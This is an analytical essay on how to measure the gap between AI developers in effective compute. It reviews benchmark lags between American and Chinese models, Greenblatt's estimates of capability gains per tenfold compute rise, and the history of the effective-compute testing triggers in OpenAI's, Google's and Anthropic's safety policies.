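| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | More than 7 months |

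AISI's overall estimate of the lead is 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, though V4-Pro's result on the cyber range falls outside that estimate. AISI treats cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls partway through a range lacks the hacking skill for that step or the ability to keep following a long plan.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is similar to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks but only to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, overall. That is a lag of about 4 months on cyber tasks and 6 months overall. Later results for open-weight models are closer to the 6-month figure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6 to 7 months on cyber benchmarks in October 2026, and about 7 months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Epoch AI also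 found that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

Inverting the formula converts a lag of $t$ years into a lead of $g^t$. At 15-fold growth a year, a lag of 4 months corresponds to a lead of about 2.5, and 7 months to a lead of about 5. The sixfold lead in the running example is therefore slightly larger than the lead these tests imply for the best American companies over the best Chinese ones.

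The lags are shorter than the difference in resources would suggest. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If training runs differed by the same ratio and software were equal, the lag would be at least 10 months. Z.ai may have put a larger share of its compute into its final run, or its software may be better than Anthropic's, but the shorter lags can be explained without either, because a follower aiming at a level that someone has already reached can improve at the catch-up rate. With software improving at MIRI's median catch-up rate of 16-fold a year and training compute growing 5-fold, a sixfold lead amounts to a lag of only 5 months.

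Published benchmarks probably also understate the lead. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers optimise harder for the public ones. The leading companies also don't always release their best models.

### What ten times the effective compute buys

Knowing that B is 8 months behind doesn't tell us how much more A's model can do. In June 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tried to answer a version of this question for AI systems that are already about as good as the best human researchers. He forecasts a millionfold rise in effective compute in the year after AI research becomes fully automatic, and he wanted to know what that would mean in practice. He also estimates that effective compute ordinarily grows 15-fold a year, so a millionfold rise is about five years of ordinary progress.

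He divides the gain from better algorithms among more copies of the model running at once, faster copies, and smarter copies. He guesses that each tenfold rise in effective compute could give a developer 3 times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast and also smarter.

Greenblatt measures quality in two ways. The simpler one is rank within a profession. Moving from the 1,000th best software engineer to the 100th best is a tenfold improvement, and he guesses that ten times the effective compute gives a 20-fold improvement. For an AI that is better than everyone, he suggests imagining the best engineer across many Earths. He prefers the other measure, standard deviations, a unit of spread. About two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average, and about one in 740 lies more than three above it. He guesses that ten times the effective compute adds about 1.2 standard deviations.

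| | Tenfold rise | Sixfold lead | Millionfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | 3 times | 2.4 times | 730 times |
| Speed | 1.25 times | 1.2 times | 3.8 times |
| Quality, as rank | 20 times | 10 times | 64 million times |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 1.2 | 0.9 | 7.2 |

If these numbers applied to A and B, A's model would be better than B's by roughly as much as the 100th best person in a field is better than the 1,000th best, and A could run more than twice as many copies on the same chips. That would be a large difference between two employees, but it would not make A's model a different kind of mind. By contrast, Greenblatt expects the millionfold rise to turn 20,000 copies of a top researcher, each working 50 times as fast as a human, into 20 million copies that work 200 times as fast as a human and are about 6 standard deviations beyond the best humans.

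The estimate of 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold rise in effective compute is a compromise between sources that disagree. GPT-4 used perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5 and beat it by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.2 on the LSAT and 1.9 on AP calculus. From exams, Greenblatt therefore estimates a gain of about 1 standard deviation per tenfold rise. OpenAI's successive reasoning models, o1-preview, o1 and o3, each improved by about 1 standard deviation on competition programming and mathematics, and OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1.

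Other comparisons give much larger gains. Human brain volume has a standard deviation of about 12%, and people with brains one standard deviation larger score about 0.3 standard deviations higher on IQ tests. Extending that to a brain ten times the size gives a gain of 6 standard deviations. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the 1,000th best human to better than anyone between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, which implies about 4 standard deviations per tenfold rise in compute. Greenblatt puts little weight on the brain comparison, and he notes that Go programs' actual progress through the human range was slower than the AlphaGo Zero estimate implies.

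He calls the post "more speculative and confusing" than his usual work and attaches "huge error bars" to the estimate. He later added that the estimates apply to AI systems that can already automate research, and that the gain at present capability levels is probably substantially lower. So the column for a sixfold lead shouldn't be read as a description of any two companies in 2026.

His later clarification also limits the estimates to effective compute gained through algorithms. Research teams often find improvements that make a model cheaper or faster without making it smarter, alongside those that improve quality. A team that pursued only quality would gain perhaps 1.3 or 1.4 standard deviations per tenfold rise, slightly more than 1.2. Greenblatt expects smaller gains in cost and speed when a developer simply adds chips, and the resulting larger network also costs more to run. In the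 running example, A leads by a factor of 3 in compute and 2 in software, so Greenblatt's estimates apply only to the software part, which is the smaller of the two.

### Equal ratios, unequal gaps

Greenblatt measures quality both in standard deviations and by rank within a profession, and the two measures can't both be right. In a field of 2 million people, a gain of 1.2 standard deviations moves the median member from rank 1,000,000 to about 230,000, a fourfold improvement. The same gain moves someone already 3 standard deviations above the median from rank 2,700 to 27, a 100-fold improvement. On the rank measure, both should have improved by the same factor. He thinks rank may fit better around the level of top humans and standard deviations better beyond it. If every tenfold rise in effective compute gives the same step on one scale, it gives steps of different sizes on the other.

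The value of a lead also depends on the task. On a long task where one failure ends the attempt, a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing. Suppose a model attempts a 32-step attack like the one on The Last Ones, has the same chance of success at each step, and can't retry. At 90% per step it finishes 3% of the time, at 95% it finishes 19%, and at 99% it finishes 72%. Real models can retry, so the effect is weaker in practice, but a modest lead can still determine whether a model can do the task at all. The same lead has almost no value on a task that both models can already do.

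Greenblatt expects some fields to have steep diminishing returns, so that an AI far beyond the best human there would accomplish little more than that human. AI research doesn't look like such a field to him, because the best researchers at a company seem to achieve much more than the median ones. How far that pattern continues above the human range is unknown.

Progress is also uneven over time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 8 months. By February it had revised that to 4.7 months, and then Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did much better than the new trend predicted. AISI warns that GLM-5.2's four-month lag on short tasks doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match those two. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found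 that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, was still significantly below the latest leading models. A four-month lag leaves a much larger gap in capability when it spans a jump like the one Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made than when progress is slower.

With automated research, a lead in months would no longer indicate the size of the lead in capability. Suppose A leads B sixfold in effective compute when A automates its research, and A's effective compute then grows a millionfold over the next year at a constant rate. B, still growing 15-fold a year, reaches A's starting level in 8 months. By then A's effective compute has grown about 9,000-fold. B is 8 months behind on both dates, but A's lead has grown from sixfold to about 9,000-fold. At 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold rise in effective compute, the gap in quality has grown from 0.9 to 4.8 standard deviations.

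## What do the effective-compute thresholds in developers' safety policies measure?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each publish a safety policy promising to test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and to add safeguards if a model comes close to having them. All three once used effective compute to decide when new tests were due. The threshold was a twofold rise for OpenAI, fourfold for Anthropic and sixfold for Google. Each company compared its model with an earlier one of its own, so the thresholds measured how much its effective compute had grown since its last tests. All three have since dropped these triggers.

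### Why tie tests to effective compute?

Thorough tests take too long to repeat for every small update, so developers can use a set rise in effective compute to decide when to test again. Effective compute combines training compute with software efficiency, so a model with 1.6 times the training compute and software 2.5 times as efficient counts as a fourfold rise. A threshold based on training compute alone would miss better software. Fixed test dates would be simple, but a company might finish a much larger training run between them.

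This is much easier to measure than the difference between two companies. The developer knows its own training compute, has both recipes and can run the same tests on both models. It also only has to extend the older model's scaling curve by less than one order of magnitude, while the MIT researchers extended theirs by almost five.

### OpenAI's twofold rise

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, OpenAI promised to test its models as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a "major algorithmic breakthrough". In its summary of the policy, which the newsletter writer thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised tests at every doubling of effective compute during training runs, so a company following the policy would have to stop and test partway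 through a large run.

OpenAI did not define effective compute. If the term has its usual meaning, it already includes better software, so a breakthrough that more than doubled efficiency would set off the first trigger. The second trigger would matter only for advances that effective compute doesn't capture, such as a new method that gives a model an ability without lowering its loss much. If OpenAI meant something closer to raw compute, the second trigger would have to cover all software progress, and many smaller improvements could add up without any of them counting as a "breakthrough".

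### Google's sixfold rise

In version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated May 17, 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models for every sixfold rise in effective compute and for every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model).

Google also used the sixfold figure to set a safety buffer. It planned "early warning" tests that a model would pass while it was still at least a factor of 6 in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, away from a dangerous capability. If a model would become dangerous at an effective compute of $6\times10^{27}$ FLOP, for example, it should pass the early warning tests by $10^{27}$. If Google tests a model at $0.9\times10^{27}$ and it doesn't pass, the next tests come at $5.4\times10^{27}$, still below the dangerous level. The buffer works only if Google can tell from a model's test results how far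 it is from the dangerous capability, and sudden jumps in capability make this harder.

Google defined effective compute as a measure of a model's performance that uses scaling laws to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute. Multiplying the four together would count model size and dataset size twice, because training compute is already about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The definition makes sense if the scaling laws convert a model's performance into a single equivalent amount of compute.

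Google also estimated that a sixfold rise in effective compute would correspond to a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times as large, though it cautioned that there is no direct relationship between the two. That range fits a rise that comes mostly from training compute. When a developer enlarges the network and the training text in equal proportion, a sixfold rise in compute makes the network $\sqrt{6}$, or about 2.4, times as large. If better software supplies a factor of 1.5, compute has to rise only fourfold and the network doubles. With training compute growing 5-fold a year and software efficiency 3-fold, a sixfold rise in effective compute would combine a rise of about 2.9-fold in compute with one of 2.1-fold in software efficiency, and the network would be only 1.7 times as large.

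### Anthropic's fourfold rise

Anthropic's policy had the most detailed definition. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on May 14, 2025, the company ran a full set of tests if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through them. That meant at least one of the following:

- the model did better on automated tests in areas related to the risks, by an amount equal to a fourfold or greater rise in effective compute
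- six months of fine-tuning and other methods of getting more out of a model had accumulated

The staff member in charge of the policy could also order a full set of tests. Otherwise, no more testing was necessary. Anthropic aimed to finish the tests and make the decision that followed within about a month.

Anthropic defined a $K$-fold increase in effective compute as an improvement in a pretrained model's performance on relevant tasks equal to the improvement from training the baseline model with $K$ times as much compute. $K$ is therefore the ratio of the two models' values of $E = M \times C$, with the baseline model's recipe as the reference software. If the baseline is the last fully tested model, the reference changes after every full round of tests. Two successive fourfold increases then amount to a sixteenfold increase relative to the first model's recipe only if the scaling curves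 are parallel.

Anthropic planned to measure effective compute during pre-training on a weighted mix of datasets related to the dangers it was watching for, such as coding and science. The policy doesn't give the weights, though they could affect whether a model gets full tests. Suppose a new model's effective compute rises 8-fold on coding and 1.5-fold on science, and Anthropic averages the two on a log scale. With equal weights, the overall rise is 3.5-fold and the model doesn't need full tests. If coding has two thirds of the weight, the overall rise is 4.6-fold and the model does need them.

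### A separate clock for fine-tuning

Anthropic measured fine-tuning in calendar time because it had no more precise metric for its effect. It did the same for other improvements, such as better prompts and better software for letting a model work on long tasks. The interval was three months until October 2024, when the company changed it to six because testing so often left its teams too little time to test more thoroughly or improve their methods.

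At the policy's informal estimate of a threefold yearly gain from post-training, six months of progress gives a factor of about 1.7. A model could therefore have a combined gain of almost 7-fold ($4 \times 1.7$) while staying just under both triggers. On the same estimate, Google's sixfold threshold and three-month limit allow almost 8-fold, so the two policies were closer than the figures 4 and 6 suggest.

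The six-month testing interval works well only if gains from fine-tuning arrive at a steady pace, and the gains from reasoning techniques in late 2024 did not. Read literally, Anthropic's definition covers only improvements in a pretrained model, so a gain from reinforcement learning would not count towards the fourfold rise in effective compute. Such a gain would still be tested within six months, and the officer in charge could order tests sooner.

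### When equal effective compute counts as equal capability

Anthropic also used effective compute to decide when to pause a training run. If a model needed the company's stricter security standard, called ASL-3, and the company couldn't yet meet it, Anthropic promised not to train other models with "comparable or greater capabilities", which it defined as at least as much effective compute as the restricted model. The company would monitor each new model during pre-training, compare it with the restricted model, and pause if the new model matched it.

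This rule needs a more precise measurement than the fourfold trigger does. Scaling curves are so flat that a 1% error in loss can change a result from 0.9 times to 1.1 times, so a measured value near 1 would be weak evidence of whether the new model was above or below 1. The weighted average is also a problem, because a model could be well ahead of the restricted one in coding but behind it in science, and score below 1 overall.

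The fourfold figure was also a default limit on how much a model's effective compute could rise before its next tests. If tests showed that a model was just below a dangerous capability, the officer in charge could set a lower limit on further training until the ASL-3 measures were in place.

Anthropic warned that measuring effective compute was an open research question and said it would explore different methods. It also said that the concept was fairly new and that it might switch to a similar metric.

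### How the three triggers compare

The next table shows how much each rise in effective compute would lower the loss, using the power law from Kaplan and colleagues, and how long the rise takes if effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The last column assumes a training run that uses the same software as the last tested model but ends with eight times its compute.

| Trigger | Fall in loss | Time to reach it | Tests due during the run |
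|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (OpenAI) | 3.4% | 3 months | At 25%, 50% and 100% of the run |
| 4-fold (Anthropic) | 6.7% | 6 months | At 50% |
| 6-fold (Google) | 8.6% | 8 months | At 75% |

The difference between a fourfold and a sixfold rise in effective compute corresponds to only a 2% difference in loss. Different test data could change a measurement by that much, so Anthropic's trigger wasn't necessarily stricter than Google's. OpenAI's trigger is even harder to compare because OpenAI gives no definition.

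The middle column also shows that at 15-fold growth a year, Anthropic's two triggers would be met at about the same time, because effective compute rises fourfold in about six months, the time limit in the fine-tuning trigger. If growth slowed to 9-fold a year, the fourfold rise would take about seven and a half months, and the fine-tuning trigger would usually be met first.

### What replaced the triggers

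The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, released on April 15, 2025, bases testing on what the company plans to release or use. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, AI agents that substantially advance the frontier even if only OpenAI uses them, major changes to how people can use an existing model, and smaller updates with unexpectedly large gains. OpenAI also tests a model during development if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

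OpenAI noted that advances in reasoning were producing new capabilities with less training than before, which let it release better models more often. That weakens the case for a trigger based on the amount of training. OpenAI responded by relying on automated tests it could run on each release, with occasional deeper studies to check them.

OpenAI was rewriting the policy again by August 2026. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company's models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dated from 2023. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, links the rewrite to Astra, a model that had come close to the "critical" level of ability in cyberattacks. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level,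 and still linked to its page on the April 2025 update. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* organised safeguards by stage, from isolated test environments during research to protection against misuse after release.

Google has also dropped its sixfold trigger. Under version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on April 17, the company does a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. For later versions of the same model, it checks after each post-training run whether the model has meaningful new capabilities or performs much better. It looks at characteristics such as the model's size, the kinds of input it handles, and its scores on general benchmarks. If the gain is large enough to undermine Google's reasons for considering the risk acceptable, the company does another full assessment.

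Google kept the idea of a buffer but no longer specifies its size. It sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment, and it may test more often or move the thresholds if progress speeds up. This is more flexible than a sixfold rule and can account for post-training gains, but it gives outsiders no number they can use to check whether Google is keeping to its policy.

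Anthropic dropped its fourfold trigger on February 24, 2026, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite. The company explained that its old policy had committed it to safeguards regardless of what competitors did, and argued that if it paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. It therefore separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. This reasoning concerns the promise to pause and doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped the trigger.

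Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has a publication schedule in place of the fourfold trigger, which now appears only in the list of past changes. Anthropic promises a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. For a model that only the company uses, it promises an analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misbehaviour or from automating research. The policy sets no number for "significantly", so Anthropic decides case by case.

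### From 1,000-fold to 81-fold

Anthropic also used effective compute to describe a dangerous speed of progress. The worry is that AI systems could do so much AI research that capabilities improve faster than anyone can check them. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set its highest threshold for this at two years of average progress in a single year, measured by the effective compute of the world's most capable model. Anthropic took the period from early 2018 to early 2024 as its baseline and estimated the average yearly growth by multiplying three factors:

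$$4.2 \text{ (training compute)} \times 2.8 \text{ (algorithms)} \times 3 \text{ (post-training)} \approx 35$$

Two years of this is $35^2$, or about 1,200, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

Version 3.0 kept the idea of fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one but gave no figure. A footnote in version 3.4 adds an example. If a year of baseline progress involves a threefold increase in compute and a threefold improvement in algorithms, Anthropic calls the combination a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate of progress would then mean about an 81-fold scale-up in a year.

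A year of ordinary progress multiplies effective compute by 9. A year at twice that rate equals two years of ordinary progress, so it multiplies effective compute by $9\times9=81$. Ordinary progress doubles effective compute every 3.8 months, and twice the rate doubles it every 1.9 months. An 18-fold rise, double the ordinary 9-fold, would equal only about 1.3 years of ordinary progress.

The drop from 1,000 to 81 looks like a much lower threshold, but the rule is the same and only the assumed baseline differs.

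| Baseline | Yearly growth | Double the rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2026 example | 9-fold | 81-fold |
| Compute 5-fold, software 3-fold | 15-fold | 225-fold |
| Anthropic's 2025 estimate | 35-fold | About 1,200-fold |

Any error in the baseline is squared in the threshold, so misjudging yearly growth by a factor of 2 puts the threshold off by a factor of 4. A fixed figure such as 1,000 is therefore risky. If the true baseline were 9-fold growth per year, a company waiting for a 1,000-fold rise would be waiting for more than three years of progress in one year.

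Anthropic can avoid much of this uncertainty by measuring capability directly. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, gaining twice as many points a year means twice the rate of progress, whatever the slope of the scaling curve. The latest version of Anthropic's safety policy is written in terms of "aggregate capabilities" and mentions effective compute only in an example.

More compute alone could also multiply effective compute by 81 in a year, so Anthropic adds a condition. It must be plausible that the doubled rate of progress is largely due to AI systems doing research or engineering work, rather than to more staff or chips. In the footnote's example, if training compute kept growing only threefold a year, software would have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which is three years of software progress in one. Anthropic also notes that doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily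 double the rate of progress.

Anthropic's July 2026 revision covers the case where AI tools only offset a slowdown. Suppose a shortage of chips would have slowed progress to 3-fold a year, but AI tools keep it at 9-fold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without the tools, but no faster than before. Under the revision, this would not cross the threshold, because the trend could well continue at the same pace. To cross it, progress must be twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest rate over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Anthropic admits that the threshold has proved difficult to define in practice.

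The other two companies wrote similar thresholds. Google's 2024 policy gave a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of a dangerous level. If that means three years of software progress in one year, and software normally improves threefold a year, then software would improve 27-fold. With threefold growth in compute, effective compute would grow 81-fold, the same as in Anthropic's example. Google's 2026 version instead refers to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

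OpenAI's 2023 policy used compute efficiency to test a model's ability to do AI research. One example of its highest risk level was a model that could find and confirm a twofold efficiency improvement by itself. Most single changes in the MIT experiments gained less than that, so the test is demanding. The 2025 version measures time instead. Its "critical" level includes AI research that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. At five times the ordinary rate, 15-fold yearly growth would become about 760,000-fold, close to the millionfold growth in a year that Greenblatt forecasts after AI research is fully automated. OpenAI's level is therefore much further from ordinary progress than Anthropic's.

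### What the companies promised to publish

Outsiders could check whether a model had reached a threshold only if the company published the rise in effective compute it had measured, and none of these policies requires that. Anthropic promised in 2025 to publish summaries of its test reports, without sensitive details, when it released a model. OpenAI promises to describe the scope of its tests, the results for each risk it tracks, and its reasons for releasing the model. In its current reports, Anthropic may remove technical details of its models and training methods, though it has to disclose each removal.

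The figure could also reveal a company's software progress. If effective compute rises fivefold while training compute doubles, the company's software has become about 2.5 times as efficient.

Anthropic also planned for an outside party to review, about once a year, only whether it had followed its procedures. A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic ran full tests after measuring a fourfold rise without judging whether the measurement was right. An outsider who knew only that Anthropic had run full tests could not infer that it had measured such a rise, because the six-month clock or a decision by the officer in charge could have prompted them.

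## Could developers' thresholds measure the gap between them?

Suppose developers A and B both test their models after set rises in effective compute and publish the rises they measure. A, which tests at every fourfold rise, reports that its newest model has 16 times the effective compute of its baseline model. B, which tests at every sixfold rise, reports a sixfold rise over its own baseline. Dividing 16 by 6 would not give A's lead over B, because the two companies started from different models.

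### The missing ratio

Let $E_A^0$ be the effective compute of A's baseline model and $K_A$ the rise that A reports, so that $E_A = K_A E_A^0$. With the same symbols for B, A's lead is

$$\frac{E_A}{E_B} = \frac{K_A}{K_B}\times\frac{E_A^0}{E_B^0}$$

The two reports give $K_A/K_B$, which is 2.7, but not the ratio of the baselines, which is the lead of one older model over another. An outsider who could measure that ratio could measure the current lead the same way, without the reports.

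| A's baseline relative to B's | Lead now |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | B by 3.75 |
| 0.375 | Neither |
| 1 | A by 2.7 |
| 2.25 | A by 6 |

The sixfold lead of the running example requires A's baseline to have been 2.25 times B's.

A developer can also increase its effective compute quickly and still be far behind. If a newcomer goes from $10^{23}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP while the leader goes from $5\times10^{25}$ to $10^{26}$, the newcomer reports a 100-fold rise and the leader a twofold rise, but the leader is still ten times ahead.

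The figures also depend on when each company last tested. If both companies' effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and A finished a full round of tests a month ago while B finished one five months ago, A reports a 1.25-fold rise since its tests and B reports a 3.1-fold rise.

Outsiders would probably learn even less, since a company may reveal that it ran new tests without giving the measurement that prompted them. If A has met two fourfold triggers since its baseline but not a third, its rise is between 16 and 64 times. If B has met one sixfold trigger but not a second, its rise is between 6 and 36 times. So $K_A/K_B$ could be anything from 0.44 to 10.7, even before accounting for the baselines.

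### Equal baselines wouldn't be enough

Even if A and B started from equally capable models, an outsider could divide one company's figure by the other's to measure the gap only if both had measured the same thing. Anthropic and OpenAI didn't plan to do that. Anthropic chose a mix of tasks related to the dangers it was watching for, while OpenAI never defined effective compute. Suppose A's effective compute has risen 16-fold on code and 4-fold on general text, and B's has risen 6-fold on general text. If A reports its code figure and B its general-text figure, A appears to lead by a factor of 2.7, but on general text B leads by a factor of 1.5.

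Post-training causes a similar problem. Anthropic and Google tracked it by elapsed time, separately from effective compute. If B's sixfold figure includes a year of post-training gains worth a factor of 3, B's rise from everything else is only twofold. Excluding those gains raises A's advantage from a factor of 2.7 to a factor of 8.

Each company also uses its own recipe as the reference software. If A's scaling curve is 15% steeper than B's, a 16-fold rise in effective compute along A's curve improves the model as much as a 24-fold rise along B's.

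### What a common baseline would take

The best argument for using the thresholds is that the companies have data that outsiders lack. In the running example, an outsider who estimated compute and software separately could place A's lead only between 1.6 and 22. A and B each know their own training compute and have their own recipe, scaling curves and unreleased models. If both measured their models against one shared baseline, $E_A^0/E_B^0$ would be exactly 1, and dividing the two reported figures would give the lead.

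Somebody would have to publish the reference recipe, including its training text, and train it at several sizes to draw the scaling curve. DeepSeek-V3 reportedly cost $5.6 million for about $3.3\times10^{24}$ FLOP. At that price per operation, a reference run of $10^{25}$ FLOP would cost about $17 million and one of $10^{26}$ about $170 million. A shared project would probably stop near $10^{25}$ and extend the line from there. In the running example, B's model is at $10^{26}$ and A's is at $6\times10^{26}$, so the line has to reach almost two orders of magnitude beyond the last run. If the true slope there is 20% lower than the measured one, an apparent sixfold lead is really 9.4-fold. If it is 20% higher, the lead is 4.5-fold. This error is large, but much smaller than the outsider's. Somebody would also have to replace the recipe whenever the leading models could do things that models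 trained with it could not learn at any scale.

A third party would have to write the tests and keep them unpublished, so that neither company could train on them. The tests should give separate results for areas such as coding and science.

Measuring the lead doesn't require either company to declare its training compute, because a checker can use a model's score to read its effective compute off the shared curve. Declared compute lets the checker split the lead into hardware and software, and it helps to catch errors. If A declares $3\times10^{26}$ FLOP and its score corresponds to $6\times10^{26}$, its multiplier is 2, which is believable. If the multiplier were 50, the checker would suspect that A had seen the tests or had left out some of its compute, perhaps the compute for a larger model whose outputs it trained on.

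Both companies would also have to count reinforcement learning in the same way and allow their models the same number of tokens per answer. Each would have to submit its most capable model as of the same date, even if only its own staff can use it.

With a shared baseline, the thresholds could measure the gap without anyone publishing an effective-compute figure. Every company would use the same milestones, say 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 times the reference model, and would announce only the date it passed each one. If A passed a milestone in March and B passed it in November, B was 8 months behind, and this calculation doesn't assume a growth rate. However, outsiders would learn the size of the gap only when B passed the milestone. In June, they would know only that A's lead was at least three months, and by November A would have advanced further.

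### Who could check the figures?

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), the company has started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic considers compute and training information too commercially sensitive to publish, and offers access to evaluators instead. This arrangement would suit measuring one developer's lead over another, because an evaluator could confirm a company's figures without publishing them.

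The terms are less suitable in some ways. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but cannot see the models' architecture. They could still run shared tests on internal models and read the scores off a shared curve, but they couldn't retrain Anthropic's recipe at a smaller scale to check its multiplier independently. Anthropic's safety policy also bars the outside reviewers of its risk reports from disclosing a model's architecture, cost or size.

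Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly. An estimate of the company's lead would be an obvious candidate for redaction. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published because they feared leaking trade secrets.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls them credible partners but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September. METR, one of the four, also works at Anthropic, so it now has some access to both companies. It could in principle give both companies' models the same tests on the same day. But its work at Anthropic is risk assessment, and both companies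 would have to agree to let it use one company's data to judge the other's position.

Mowshowitz also mentions that OpenAI later released data on the perplexity of its models over time. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so it can be used to estimate effective compute. Under the power law from Kaplan and colleagues, if one model has a loss of 2.0, a model with six times the effective compute would have a loss of 1.83, and a perplexity of 6.2 instead of 7.4. An outsider could compare two companies this way only if both measured perplexity on the same text and corrected for differences in how they split it into tokens.

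Experts told Reuters they were concerned about the evaluators' independence because the companies choose them. A public agency would avoid that problem. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei wants mandatory testing by qualified third parties for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, with a government agency able to block models. Every developer under the agency's authority would take the same tests. But an American agency would have no power to inspect a Chinese developer, and much of the interest in leads concerns China.

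A checker would have to watch for both overstated and understated leads. A company raising money or selling to customers benefits from appearing far ahead. A company benefits from appearing closer to its rivals if it has promised to slow down when ahead, or if it argues against regulation on the ground that competitors are catching up. Unpublished tests make a lead hard to overstate. Understating one is easier, because a company can hold back its best model or put little effort into getting good results from it, and only someone with access to internal models would notice.

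Karnofsky (2026) describes this kind of pressure in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he explains his reasons for the rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, which he led. Under the old version, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher danger thresholds could have forced a very costly pause. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions.

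### A promise that depends on a lead

Anthropic can't apply one promise in its current policy without some measure of the gap. If it has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and release as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress has reached the doubled rate in Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

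The policy gives no unit for "significant" and no length of time for "soon". Suppose developer A, with its sixfold lead over B, made the same promise and stopped improving its models entirely while B's effective compute kept growing 15-fold a year. The length of the promised delay would depend on how those terms were defined.

| Smallest lead that counts as significant | Longest delay |
|---|---|
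| 1.5-fold | 6.1 months |
| 2-fold | 4.9 months |
| 4-fold | 1.8 months |
| More than 6-fold | None |

Uncertainty about the lead matters just as much. If "significant" means twofold and A's lead could be between 1.6-fold and 22-fold, the promise could require a delay of anywhere from zero to 10.6 months.

The wording also requires "clear evidence" of Anthropic's lead before the promise applies, but only a change of belief to end the delay. If nobody can measure the gap well, the promise will usually not apply.

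Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether such a scenario has arisen, and will have to use its judgement. Karnofsky, who defends this most fully, says it is very hard for Anthropic to know its competitors' safeguards and, to a significant extent, their models' capabilities, especially for models still in training or used only internally. A rigid rule could therefore commit Anthropic to something very burdensome that nobody thinks is good for the company or the world. He describes the promises about competitors as a signal of intentions and doesn't claim that they solve the coordination problem. A future version might tighten them.

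Anthropic's experience with other numbers supports him. When it announced version 3, Anthropic (2026) said that its preset capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, and that the science of evaluation couldn't definitively determine whether a model had passed one. Its first policy had a sixfold safety buffer, which it dropped in 2024 because it couldn't predict precisely how large a buffer it needed. Estimating the distance to a competitor is harder than estimating how far one's own model is from a threshold.

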